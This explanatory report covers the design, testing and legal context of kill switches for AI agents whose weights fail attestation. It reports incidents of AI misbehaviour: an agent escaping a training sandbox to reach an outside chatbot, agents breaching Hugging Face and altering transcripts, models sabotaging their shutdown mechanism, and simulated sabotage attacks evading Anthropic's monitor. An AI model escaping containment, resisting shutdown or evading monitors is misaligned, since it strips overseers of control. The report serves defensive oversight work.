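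Agents that manage equipment can't always halt immediately. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that may have to secure a heavy load before it stops. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that the state with the least risk depends on the robot and its task. Reaching that state may mean stopping, retreating, unloading safely or handing control to a person.

If agents that monitor patients' readings on a hospital ward and alert nurses to problems are halted, the nurses may take the silence to mean that every patient is fine. The nurses need a handover. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that it cover the current state, the hazard, the task under way, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond. It should also record who has taken control, so that neither side assumes the other is acting. After a hash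 mismatch, this information has to come from the ward's own instruments and records, because an altered model could describe the patients wrongly.

NIST, the US standards agency that publishes the catalogue, tells organisations to consider whether keeping a service running conflicts with disabling it automatically. On the ward, the switch could avoid this conflict by turning on simple alarms that sound when a reading crosses a fixed limit. It should turn them on in the same step that stops the agents.

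### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, part of a robot maker's documentation, summarises them:

- **Category 0:** cut the power at once.
- **Category 1:** stop the machine under control, then cut the power.
- **Category 2:** stop the machine under control and keep the power on.

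According to Schneider Electric, the right stop category depends on the machine's risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. A category 0 stop cuts the power soonest, but the machine may coast or drop what it is holding. *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 when there is danger and reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode.

The standard doesn't cover AI agents, so the following translation is only an analogy. "Power" here means an agent's ability to act, which comes from its credentials, network connections and access to a model.

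| Category | For an agent | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Revoke its power to act and kill it without allowing another step | The weights fail their hash check |
| 1 | Bring its work to a safe point, then revoke its power to act | The work would be dangerous if left half-finished |
| 2 | Pause it and leave its credentials valid | Planned maintenance on an approved model |

An agent with altered weights can't be trusted to carry out a category 1 stop, as a machine's controller normally can, so a separate program has to bring the agent's work to a safe point. The rule against using category 2 in an emergency also suits agents, because a paused agent with valid credentials could continue as soon as somebody resumed it. In-flight payments can continue after the agent stops, much as a machine coasts after losing power, but a fence can still block them.

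One incident may call for two categories of stop. If the agents on the odd server also controlled a pump, the company could use a category 0 stop for the agents and a category 1 stop for the pump.

### Degraded modes compared

The table lists six modes. A company can use several at once, for example by freezing the suspect server while people do its most urgent work.

| Mode | Permits | Forbids | Assumes |
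|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Logging and alarms outside the agents | All agent activity | Nobody needs the agents before the restart |
| Frozen state | Copying the server's memory | Any further step by the agents | The attacker doesn't control whatever freezes the server |
| Read-only | Searching, summarising and answering | Changing data or sending anything outside | The model is the approved one |
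| Restricted tools | A short list of low-risk actions | Every other action | The model is the approved one and the list has no dangerous gaps |
| Earlier approved model | Some or all normal work | Using the suspect agents' notes and chat history | The earlier model passes attestation on a separate, trusted machine |
| Human operation | Decisions by staff, with help from simple automation | Actions by agents | Enough trained people have the information and controls they need |

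A degraded mode can restrict tools according to their effects. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes a control system for data centres that normally tests its decisions in a simulation. When the simulation is unavailable, the system may take only actions that don't increase power use, move workloads or change network routing, and it holds all others. A rule like this also covers new tools, provided someone has worked out what each one can do.

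People can rarely do the work of a whole cluster. The twenty agents on one server together request a payment every five seconds, or 720 an hour. If a clerk needs two minutes to check and pay an invoice, the company would need 24 clerks to replace that server and 1,200 to replace the cluster. The company should decide in advance which invoices can't wait.

The company also has to make the current mode obvious. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes that the software running the agents record any degraded mode, so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation. Otherwise, a manager might see answers coming in and assume the agents are also paying the invoices.

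### Why read-only mode is not enough

*AGENTSAFE* (2025) recommends restricting an agent to reading or searching when it behaves abnormally, so it can still provide summaries and references. In its healthcare example, an agent tries to open the records of patients outside a clinician's care, and the system moves it into a restricted diagnostic mode.

Restricting what the agents can reach while the model keeps answering is reasonable if the model is known and the danger lies in the agents' access. It makes much less sense after a failed hash check, because the company no longer knows which model is producing the answers. An altered model could invent a diagnosis or tell a clerk that a supplier has changed its bank account. The clerk would then make the payment with valid credentials, and restrictions on the agents wouldn't stop it.

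Other agents can act on the bad answers too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that one compromised agent can cause cascading failures by spreading incorrect information. In Airlock's smart-home test, blocking every device command did not stop the wrong answers. The odd server produces ten outputs a second, so an hour in read-only mode would add 36,000 suspect outputs for the company to trace.

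Read-only access can also leak data. If an agent can search the web, it can put a customer's details in the search terms. A mode meant to prevent all outside effects has to block such requests too.

Read-only mode is more useful for agents that have passed their own checks. The company could use it during a short verifier outage, or while finding out which healthy agents have read suspect data. Any that have read it should stop answering until somebody cleans their memory.

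### Falling back to another model

Many systems already switch to another model when they lose their connection to the main one. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes a solar telescope at a remote station with a chain of fallbacks:

1. Normally, agents use a large model over the internet.
2. If the network fails, the agents that interpret observations produce simple data summaries without a model, and a local model is meant to take over the decisions.
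3. If the local model fails too, an older program based on fixed rules takes over.
4. If that fails, a person makes the observations.

The system switches after three failed calls in a row, each with a five-second timeout, and completes the switch within a minute. The designers had not yet measured how well the local model performs, because the station was still waiting for its GPUs. A company that relies on a fallback should test it with real work before an emergency.

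A lost connection is much easier to handle than a failed hash check. *Disconnected but resilient* (Meyer and Larmanjat, 2026) recommends that the local model keep the current context when the connection drops. That works if the first model was sound. After a failed hash check, the context may contain false statements from the altered model, and an approved model could act on them. The fallback should start from a context saved before the last good hash, or from the company's own records.

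The fallback also needs a separate, trusted machine, because whoever changed the weights on the server that failed attestation could alter a second model there just as easily. The new machine should pass its own attestation, with a fresh hash of the weights. If the attacker got in through a bug in the serving software, the company should also fix that bug or use different software, since the fallback server may otherwise fail the same way.

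An earlier model may have known weaknesses, so past approval shouldn't be enough to allow its use. The company could approve it specifically as a fallback, with an expiry date and a short list of tasks. If the work can't wait a minute or two for the weights to load, a spare server should keep the model loaded.

Some work needs a fallback that contains no AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others, covers systems that control physical equipment. It recommends failsafes that return this equipment to traditional automation or manual control, along with plans for bypassing or replacing the AI. Keeping these alternatives usable requires maintenance and regular practice for the staff.

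### What to keep and what to withdraw

Whichever modes the company chooses, it should preserve six things:

- **Logs**, on a machine where the agents can't edit them.
- **A snapshot of memory** from the suspect server.
- **The list of pending actions**, including those whose outcome is unknown.
- **The verifier**, which the company needs for checking both the fallback and the repaired server.
- **Independent safety controls**, such as payment limits, fire alarms and pressure valves.
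- **A human channel**, such as a phone line, that doesn't depend on the cluster.

Keeping the logs elsewhere protects later entries from a compromised server, but someone might still edit the stored copies. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that the independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident found attempts to fake or alter transcripts. The paper proposes recording a hash of each important message or action on a blockchain, so that investigators can detect later edits. The hash doesn't help if the record was already false when the system hashed it.

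The safety controls need their own power supply as well as their own software. A card like the one that runs NVIDIA's Sentry can keep working when the server's software fails, but it may lose power when the server does. The company should check how the card is powered before relying on it during a power cut.

The human channel should tell staff what to do. Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures*, another control from the US catalogue, calls for giving operators specific instructions, which may be to do nothing. For the odd server, the most useful instruction might be not to restart or unplug it.

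The company should also withdraw four kinds of power, with narrow exceptions:

| What to withdraw | Why | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A stolen token may work from another machine | Separate credentials for the program that completes or reverses unfinished work |
| Outbound network access | Even a search request can carry data out | A link to the evidence store |
| Creation of new agents | A new agent could continue the altered agent's plan | Replacements that the operator starts on attested machines |
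| Changes to weights or reference lists | Somebody could silence the alarm by approving the unknown hash | A correction that two people have signed |

Banks, suppliers and customers need to know about the stop too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that under common law, a principal can remain bound to someone who deals with its agent in good faith, unaware that the agent has lost its authority. If a court applied this rule to AI agents, the company might have to honour an order that an altered agent placed with a supplier who hadn't heard about the stop.

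### Preserving evidence before cutting power

Cutting the power reliably stops a server but erases its memory. CISA's *Ransomware Response* recommends disconnecting infected devices from the network, and powering them down only if that is impossible. The same order makes sense for a server that fails attestation, since an isolated machine can't send payments.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it disappears:

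1. GPU memory, including the model's intermediate calculations.
2. The full context given to the model.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The server's main memory.
5. Logs of requests and answers.
6. Document stores that the agents search.
7. Records of the agents' actions and their long-term memory.
8. Saved weights.
9. Training data and records of how developers made the model.

Investigators should start at the top, but recovering GPU memory is difficult with current tools and usually requires preparation before the incident. The context is easier to recover if the company logs it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that manipulated context may exist only briefly and be gone after the incident, so a log made while the agent works is better than a snapshot taken afterwards.

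The ranking puts weights near the bottom because developers normally have them on disk. Weights can become a high priority after a failed hash check, because an attacker may have changed only the copy in GPU memory. That copy would then be the only evidence of what the altered model was, and it disappears when the power goes off. The measuring program already has to read those weights to hash them, so the company could build it to copy them too, which would take 100 seconds per terabyte at 10 GB/s.

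If there isn't time for a full copy, the program could save only the chunks whose hashes differ from the approved model's, since the company already has the rest. But investigators would then be relying on the suspect server to identify the changed chunks correctly. A confidential GPU blocks investigators as well as attackers from reading its memory, so the copying program would have to run inside the protected boundary from the beginning.

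Copying a server can alter the evidence on it. CISA's fact sheet for operators of industrial systems warns that any action on a computer changes its memory, files and logs. Investigators should therefore freeze the server first and record each step they take. The copy may contain customer data, valid credentials and a working version of a harmful model, so the company should encrypt it, store it offline and record who has had access.

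Preserving evidence shouldn't take priority over stopping the harm. If the company can't confirm by its termination target that the server is isolated, it should cut the power unless that would endanger anyone who depends on the equipment. It would lose the contents of the server's memory but keep the logs already stored elsewhere. If isolation works, cutting the power before the memory copy is complete gains nothing.

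### Conditions for restarting

Some systems restore an agent's access automatically. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a security system with five levels of access, from normal operation down to read-only. When the system confirms an attack, it restores an earlier state and moves the agent down a level. After a set number of consecutive safe actions, such as five, the agent moves back up a level. At five actions per level and one action every two seconds, an agent could go from read-only to full access in 40 seconds.

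That may be sensible when an approved model has followed one malicious instruction, but an altered model could regain its tools by behaving well for 40 seconds. The telescope restores its main model after a single successful call, which makes sense for a network fault. If a kill switch did this after one matching hash, an attacker could put the approved weights back for the check and swap them out again afterwards.

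Before restarting agents on a server that reported an unapproved hash, the company should meet five conditions:

1. **It has found the cause.** If it can't, it should rebuild the server from a trusted source or retire it, and look for the same fault on other servers.
2. **The server has passed a fresh attestation.** This means a full hash of the weights in GPU memory and a new nonce. A stored hash or a random sample isn't enough.
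3. **The agents have new credentials.** The company has revoked everything the suspect agents could have copied.
4. **Staff have reconciled the pending actions.** They know which ones took effect, which need compensation and which they still have to carry out.
5. **Two people have approved the restart.** One could check the technical evidence while the other checks the payments and messages.

Blycha and colleagues report that NVIDIA's OpenShell issues new credentials whenever somebody restarts an agent's sandbox, which makes the old ones useless. If the company restarted the sandbox before replacing the altered weights, it would give the altered agent new credentials.

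The agents' own records need checking too. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a saved state may contain unvalidated work, and a log may include a call whose outside effect is still uncertain. Memory can also bring back bad information. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw* (2026) found that OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files and instructs the agent to read the two most recent daily files at the start of each session. An agent restarted the next morning on the approved model could still read what the altered model wrote.

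Under the US machine safety standard NFPA 79, a machine that makes a category 0 stop needs a reset to its initial state (Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*). The equivalent for agents would be to start with a clean memory and add back only information that staff have checked.

### One incident, minute by minute

Suppose the company checks the odd server every second, acts on the first unapproved hash, and holds each payment for five seconds before sending it. The times up to the stop come from the five-second budget without its confirmation step, and the later times are assumptions.

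| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The server hashes its weights and they match. A moment later, a script replaces them. |
| 14:00:01 | The server starts its next check, which covers the altered weights. |
| 14:00:01.5 | The verifier finds no match and orders the server's twenty agents to stop. |
| 14:00:04 | The gateways refuse the agents' calls. The company revokes their credentials, isolates and freezes the server, and holds payments across the cluster. |
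| 14:01 | An engineer receives the alert, confirms that no release was due, and leaves the server switched on. |
| 14:02 | The company begins copying the server's memory, which takes almost two minutes. |
| 14:05 | A trace finds three agents on other servers that read suspect outputs. The company stops them and releases the other agents' payments. |
| 14:08 | A spare server passes attestation and takes over customers' questions, using records from before 14:00:00. Clerks handle urgent invoices. |
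| 14:20 | Staff review two payments that the gateway refused when their five-second holds ended. |
| 15:00 | Engineers find that the script had copied an unregistered test model to the wrong server. They correct the script. |
| 15:30 | The rebuilt server passes a full, fresh attestation. |
| 15:45 | Two people approve the restart. The agents return with new credentials and clean memories, but can't make payments yet. |
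| 17:00 | After reviewing the agents' work, the same two people allow payments again. |

The altered model produced about 40 outputs before the stop but made no payments. It requested only one, at 14:00:02, which couldn't leave until 14:00:07, three seconds after the gateways began refusing the agents' calls. Staff should discard that request and work out the payment again from the original invoice. The only other refused payment was requested at 13:59:59.5, before the last good hash, so staff can send it again once they have checked the invoice.

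The cause turned out to be an accident, but nobody knew that for an hour. If the engineers had found signs of an attack, the company would have kept the server out of service longer and searched the other 49 for the same intrusion.

Stopping the server removed only 2% of the agents. The hold on payments disrupted the business more, delaying about 2,900 payments from healthy servers, worth $5.8 million, in just under five minutes. This assumes the trace runs much faster than Airlock's prototype could manage in a cluster of this size. If the trace took an hour, more than 35,000 payments would be waiting by the end, and the clerks could clear only the most urgent by hand.

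## What companies have built, what laws ask for and how a switch is tested

The company in that timeline could buy or copy some of the parts. Software vendors now sell products they call kill switches, and OpenAI has built one for its own research. The best-documented ones act on a person's decision or a monitor's alert, so the company would still have to connect them to its hash check.

### Products on sale

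MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, includes Agent Kill Switch in its software for managing agents. The company's example is an agent that loops through tool calls or follows a planted instruction. An operator notices and decides how much to stop. A "hard stop" cuts the agent off from the model and from other agents. The block applies at every gateway to the model, which MuleSoft calls a model proxy, so the agent can't get round it by switching to another one.

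MuleSoft doesn't mention a failed attestation as a trigger. To use the product for the odd server, the company would need the verifier to trigger the stop without waiting for somebody to click. No available scope matches the twenty agents that share one copy of the weights, so the company would have to send twenty separate stops or halt all 1,000 agents. As with any gateway to the model, the block may also miss agents that use the copy on their own server.

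The product's Restore function returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the stop. MuleSoft argues that operators will act sooner on a suspicion if a mistaken stop causes only a few seconds of downtime, which seems right for an approved model that is behaving oddly. After a failed hash check, though, Restore would be unsuitable because the agent needs a clean memory.

MuleSoft says a hard stop takes effect immediately but gives no figure in seconds. It also keeps a tamper-evident record of who intervened, when, and what the intervention affected, which would help the company reconstruct an incident.

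CrowdStrike, a security company, introduced its AI Kill Switch in November 2026. It describes the product as quick control over access to AI models and a foundation for coordinated containment of agents across its Falcon security platform. The switch therefore acts on access to the model, and the wider containment seems to be a later step. A buyer with a five-second target would need to ask CrowdStrike how fast the switch acts and whether a verdict from the buyer's own verifier can trigger it.

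NVIDIA's Sentry comes closer to an attestation trigger than MuleSoft's product, but it too needs the company's own check of the weights.

### OpenAI's Control Room

The most detailed public description of a laboratory's own switch comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 it announced a central system that tracks the research jobs using its models and can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

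1. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the engine refuses.

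The 35-second delay occurs because the engine caches recent permission decisions to avoid checking every time. A cached approval can remain valid after the order to stop, so it is in effect a lease of up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and wants the stop to be immediate. The delay may be acceptable for a training run, but in 35 seconds the 1,000 agents in the running example could make 17,500 calls, including 350 payments worth $700,000.

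The clock also starts only at the decision to intervene, so it leaves out the time the monitor takes to detect a problem. It stops when the model can produce no more output, though a program the model has already launched could keep running.

Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the inference engines refuse all the requests it governs until it works again. OpenAI's frontier research now depends entirely on Control Room, and the company has accepted that a fault in it can halt that research. OpenAI is extending Control Room to its other research jobs. Its public products have separate arrangements for taking a model offline.

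Neither description mentions hashing weights. A swapped model that behaved normally would not trigger the monitors. OpenAI could require a recent attestation before an engine serves requests, but the check would have to run outside the engine, because whoever changed the weights might also control the engine.

OpenAI uses a gentler version of the same idea for models that work on one task for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal access to such a model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. The user then reviews what happened and may let the work continue, which OpenAI allows because of false alarms. This kind of review would work poorly for a hash mismatch, because the mismatch leaves no trace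 in the session.

### An automatic stop that did not happen

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was tightening its sandboxes and network access, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. On 20 September an agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timing:

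| Time after the first successful query | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | An alert fired |
| 15 minutes | A member of staff acknowledged it |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff ended the training run by hand |

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Detection worked reasonably well and a person responded within three minutes, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. If this alert counted as severe, staff took five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's new procedure allowed. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved in this run.

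The incident is good evidence that a company can wrongly believe it has an automatic stop. It happened before OpenAI announced Control Room, so it doesn't show how well the new system works.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has focused more on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting agents down automatically (Axios). Its monitoring system can delay risky actions and alert staff when it flags suspicious behaviour. In a test from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, 40 simulated attacks were each run past the monitor ten times. The monitor missed 20 of them every time, caught eight every time and caught the other 12 only some of the time. The attacks were specially designed, but an automatic stop that relied on this monitor would have failed to trigger for half of them, however quickly it could act. METR spent three weeks attacking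 the system and found several further weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

Delaying an action, as the five-second hold on payments does, gives a stop command time to arrive, but Axios doesn't report how long Anthropic's system takes to end an agent's work.

Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, has covered models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down. The policy gives the company a reason to build a switch, but outsiders can't learn from it how Google DeepMind's internal agents would be stopped or how quickly.

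### What the laws and bills ask for

Lawmakers have mostly focused on whether someone can shut a model down and who decides. The four measures below apply to quite different parties.

| Measure | Status | Whom it addresses | Who could stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Companies developing frontier models, the most advanced ones | The company, or the Homeland Security secretary by order |
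| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026 | AI companies | The companies |
| California's executive order | Signed on 18 September 2026 | State officials | Left to the officials' further work |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law since 2024, with later dates for its duties | Providers and users of high-risk systems | The people assigned to oversee the system |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face incident. It would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. The act would also let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, according to Stan. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency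 Button Act would leave that decision to the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked that bill when Kennedy introduced it.

Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Representative Kean among the proposals to require a switch that can rapidly interrupt an AI system or restrict what it does. They note that only some of these proposals would let government officials order the use of the switch.

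Neither Lieu's office nor Stan mentions a time limit for the stop or a requirement for attestation. The only deadlines Lieu's office describes are for reporting. A separate bill from Moran would give developers seven days to report an incident and the Commerce Department 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones.

A government order is too slow for a five-second target. Officials would have to learn of the incident, decide what to do and reach someone at the company, which would take hours at best. However, an order could be carried out at the same enforcement points as an automatic shutdown. A company that can block its agents at the gateways within seconds of a failed attestation check can block them just as quickly once it receives an order.

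Stan reports that California's order directs officials to push ahead with a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models and test it regularly. Governor Newsom addressed the order to state officials, so binding private companies would probably require a further law or the use of an existing power. The regular testing is the most practical part of the order, given what happened at OpenAI two days later.

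The EU's AI Act is the oldest of the four texts and the only statute. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The article sets no time limit and doesn't require attestation. The stop it describes is written for a person to use, but the article doesn't rule out an automatic stop as well. Article 15, on security, is more relevant to a server that fails attestation, because it requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter how they perform. Hashing the weights would be one way to meet that duty.

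"High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. The hospital agents discussed earlier might well qualify, but agents that pay invoices probably don't. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most of these uses.

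The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley has published voluntary guidance on managing the risks of agents. It goes further than the laws by recommending automatic emergency shutdown when a system crosses a set threshold, with manual shutdown as a last resort (Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*). A company could treat an unapproved hash as crossing such a threshold.

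### Testing the whole chain

A drill should measure the time from the fault to the last effect of the agents' actions. The moment the agents' processes exit is easy to record, but stopping the measurement there can miss a payment that leaves a queue several seconds later.

Engineers can catch late effects by putting a dummy supplier at the far end of the real payment path. An agent on a test server sends it a harmless numbered payment every tenth of a second, and the dummy supplier logs each one as it arrives. If the engineers inject a fault at noon, the processes exit at 12:00:03 and the last payment arrives at 12:00:08, the switch has missed a five-second target by three seconds, even though the processes exited with two seconds to spare.

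The company needs at least four drills, because different faults exercise different parts of the switch.

| Fault | How to inject it | What should end the agents' power to act | What would spoil the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong hash | Change one byte of the weights in the test server's GPU memory | A stop order | Editing the approved list instead, which skips the hashing |
| Silent machine | Block the server's reports and leave its agents running | The lease running out | Switching the server off, which stops the agents anyway |
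| Verifier outage | Cut off one verifier, then all of them | Nothing at first, if a spare takes over; then the lease running out | Testing only the first stage |
| Lost stop order | Inject a wrong hash and discard every stop order | The lease running out | Letting a repeated order through |

The last drill matters because an ordinary wrong-hash drill doesn't test the lease. The stop order arrives first and stops the agents, so nobody learns whether the lease would have stopped them. The company could pass the ordinary drill every month for years with leases that never expire.

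Timing also affects the result. If the server hashes its weights every second and the engineers change the byte just before a check, they will measure a stop almost a second faster than the worst case, so they should inject faults at random moments. They should also run some drills while the network is busy. Airlock's slowest orders went to its busiest site, and a drill at a quiet hour would miss that kind of delay.

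The test agent should also be uncooperative. The Berkeley profile cites an experiment in which models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 tests. A simple script is enough if it ignores requests to stop, starts child processes and resends every payment that a gateway rejects. After the stop, the engineers should keep the dummy supplier listening until the longest-lived token expires, and try the old credentials themselves.

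A few successful drills prove little about rare delays. After 12 monthly drills without a late stop, the true share of late stops could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 drills, also without a late stop. An automatic hourly drill on a spare server would reach that number in 12.5 days without disturbing anyone. The larger drills, with several servers and a verifier outage, can then be less frequent.

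Restarting needs its own test. MuleSoft advises customers to practice both stopping and restoring an agent outside production before they have to do either for real. In an outage at OpenAI, a protective circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models, while other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took several inference engines out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. A restarted cluster of agents could likewise send all its held payments at once.

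### How often to test

A broken kill switch looks exactly like a working one until somebody needs it. Safety engineers measure this risk as the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the protection is already broken at the moment it has to act. For a single switch the usual estimate is

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

where λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. The division by two is there because a failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

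With one hidden failure every ten years, λ is 0.1 a year. If the switch is tested yearly, the average chance that it won't work when needed is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5%. With monthly tests, the chance is about 0.4%. The table also includes a less reliable switch, whose failure rate seems a fair guess for software that changes every week.

| Time between tests | One hidden failure in ten years | One hidden failure a year |
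|---|---|---|
| A year | 5% | 37% |
| A month | 0.4% | 4% |
| A week | 0.1% | 1% |
| A day | 0.01% | 0.1% |

(The formula would give 50% for the top right-hand figure. It is accurate only when a failure between two tests is unlikely, so that entry uses the exact calculation.)

Under the safety standard IEC 61508, a rarely used safety function reaches the lowest of four integrity levels if its probability of failure on demand is below 10%, and the second-lowest if it is below 1%. By this measure alone, testing monthly instead of yearly would raise the more reliable switch from the first level to the second. The standard also requires much more, including evidence about how engineers designed the software.

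The estimate assumes that every test finds every hidden failure. Suppose monthly drills find 90% of them and the rest come to light only in a full yearly drill. The total is then

(0.9 × 0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2) + (0.1 × 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.9%

The second term is larger. The 10% of failures that the monthly drill misses contribute more risk than the 90% it catches, so the company would gain more from making the drill catch more failures than from running it weekly.

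A second, independent way of stopping the agents helps a great deal. If the stop order and the lease each suffer one hidden failure in ten years, and the company tests both yearly, both will be broken at once about 0.3% of the time. That figure is far too low if the two share a weak point, such as a single gateway that carries out both.

The formula is less reliable for a software kill switch than for a valve, for two reasons. Software failures tend to follow updates instead of occurring at random, so the company should repeat the drills after every change to the verifier, the gateways or the agents' code, even if no drill is scheduled. However, a design that fails closed makes many hidden failures visible. If the verifier breaks, leases expire and the agents stop, which somebody will notice within minutes.

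### Agents already on other people's systems

All of these drills take place inside the company, and critics object that a dangerous agent may not stay there. Stan, citing Bloomberg, notes that large models run in data centres around the world, that engineers have built these to survive the loss of any one part, and that a company may not control all of them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used exposed logins to enter at least four public services. Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies after a vendor had left them a path to the internet (Rep. Lieu's office).

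How far the objection holds depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the company's servers and only its actions reach outside, cutting off its output stops it from deciding anything new. Programs it has already planted elsewhere may keep running, but they can't adapt unless they connect to another model. The September incident makes that exception more plausible, because that agent had already reached an outside chatbot.

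The objection is correct if somebody has copied the weights to a machine elsewhere. An attestation-triggered switch is especially weak here because the verifier treats silence as a failure only for machines on its list, which wouldn't include a machine nobody knows about. Banks and other services could refuse any agent that can't present a valid attestation result, which would at least keep the copy from using them. Axios describes a more ambitious 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that stop working without a valid licence. This would extend the lease to the hardware, wherever it was. Existing versions would need hardening against sophisticated attackers, and the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into every chip.

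Defenders of kill switches reply that the switch is one safeguard among several. Stanford Law School points out that stopping a parent agent doesn't stop the agents it has delegated work to. It recommends combining the stop with quarantine, controls on messages between agents, and limits on how often an agent may act and how much it may spend. Those limits apply before anyone notices a problem, and restrict what an agent can do outside the company even if the stop comes late.

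The reply is more convincing when the stop comes earlier. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, and staff had acted on the alert, a switch taking 35 seconds or an hour would have stopped those agents in time. Once an agent has reached a supplier's servers, the supplier controls the enforcement points, and the company can only ask the supplier to act. The company should know in advance whom to call there at night and which accounts to ask them to block.
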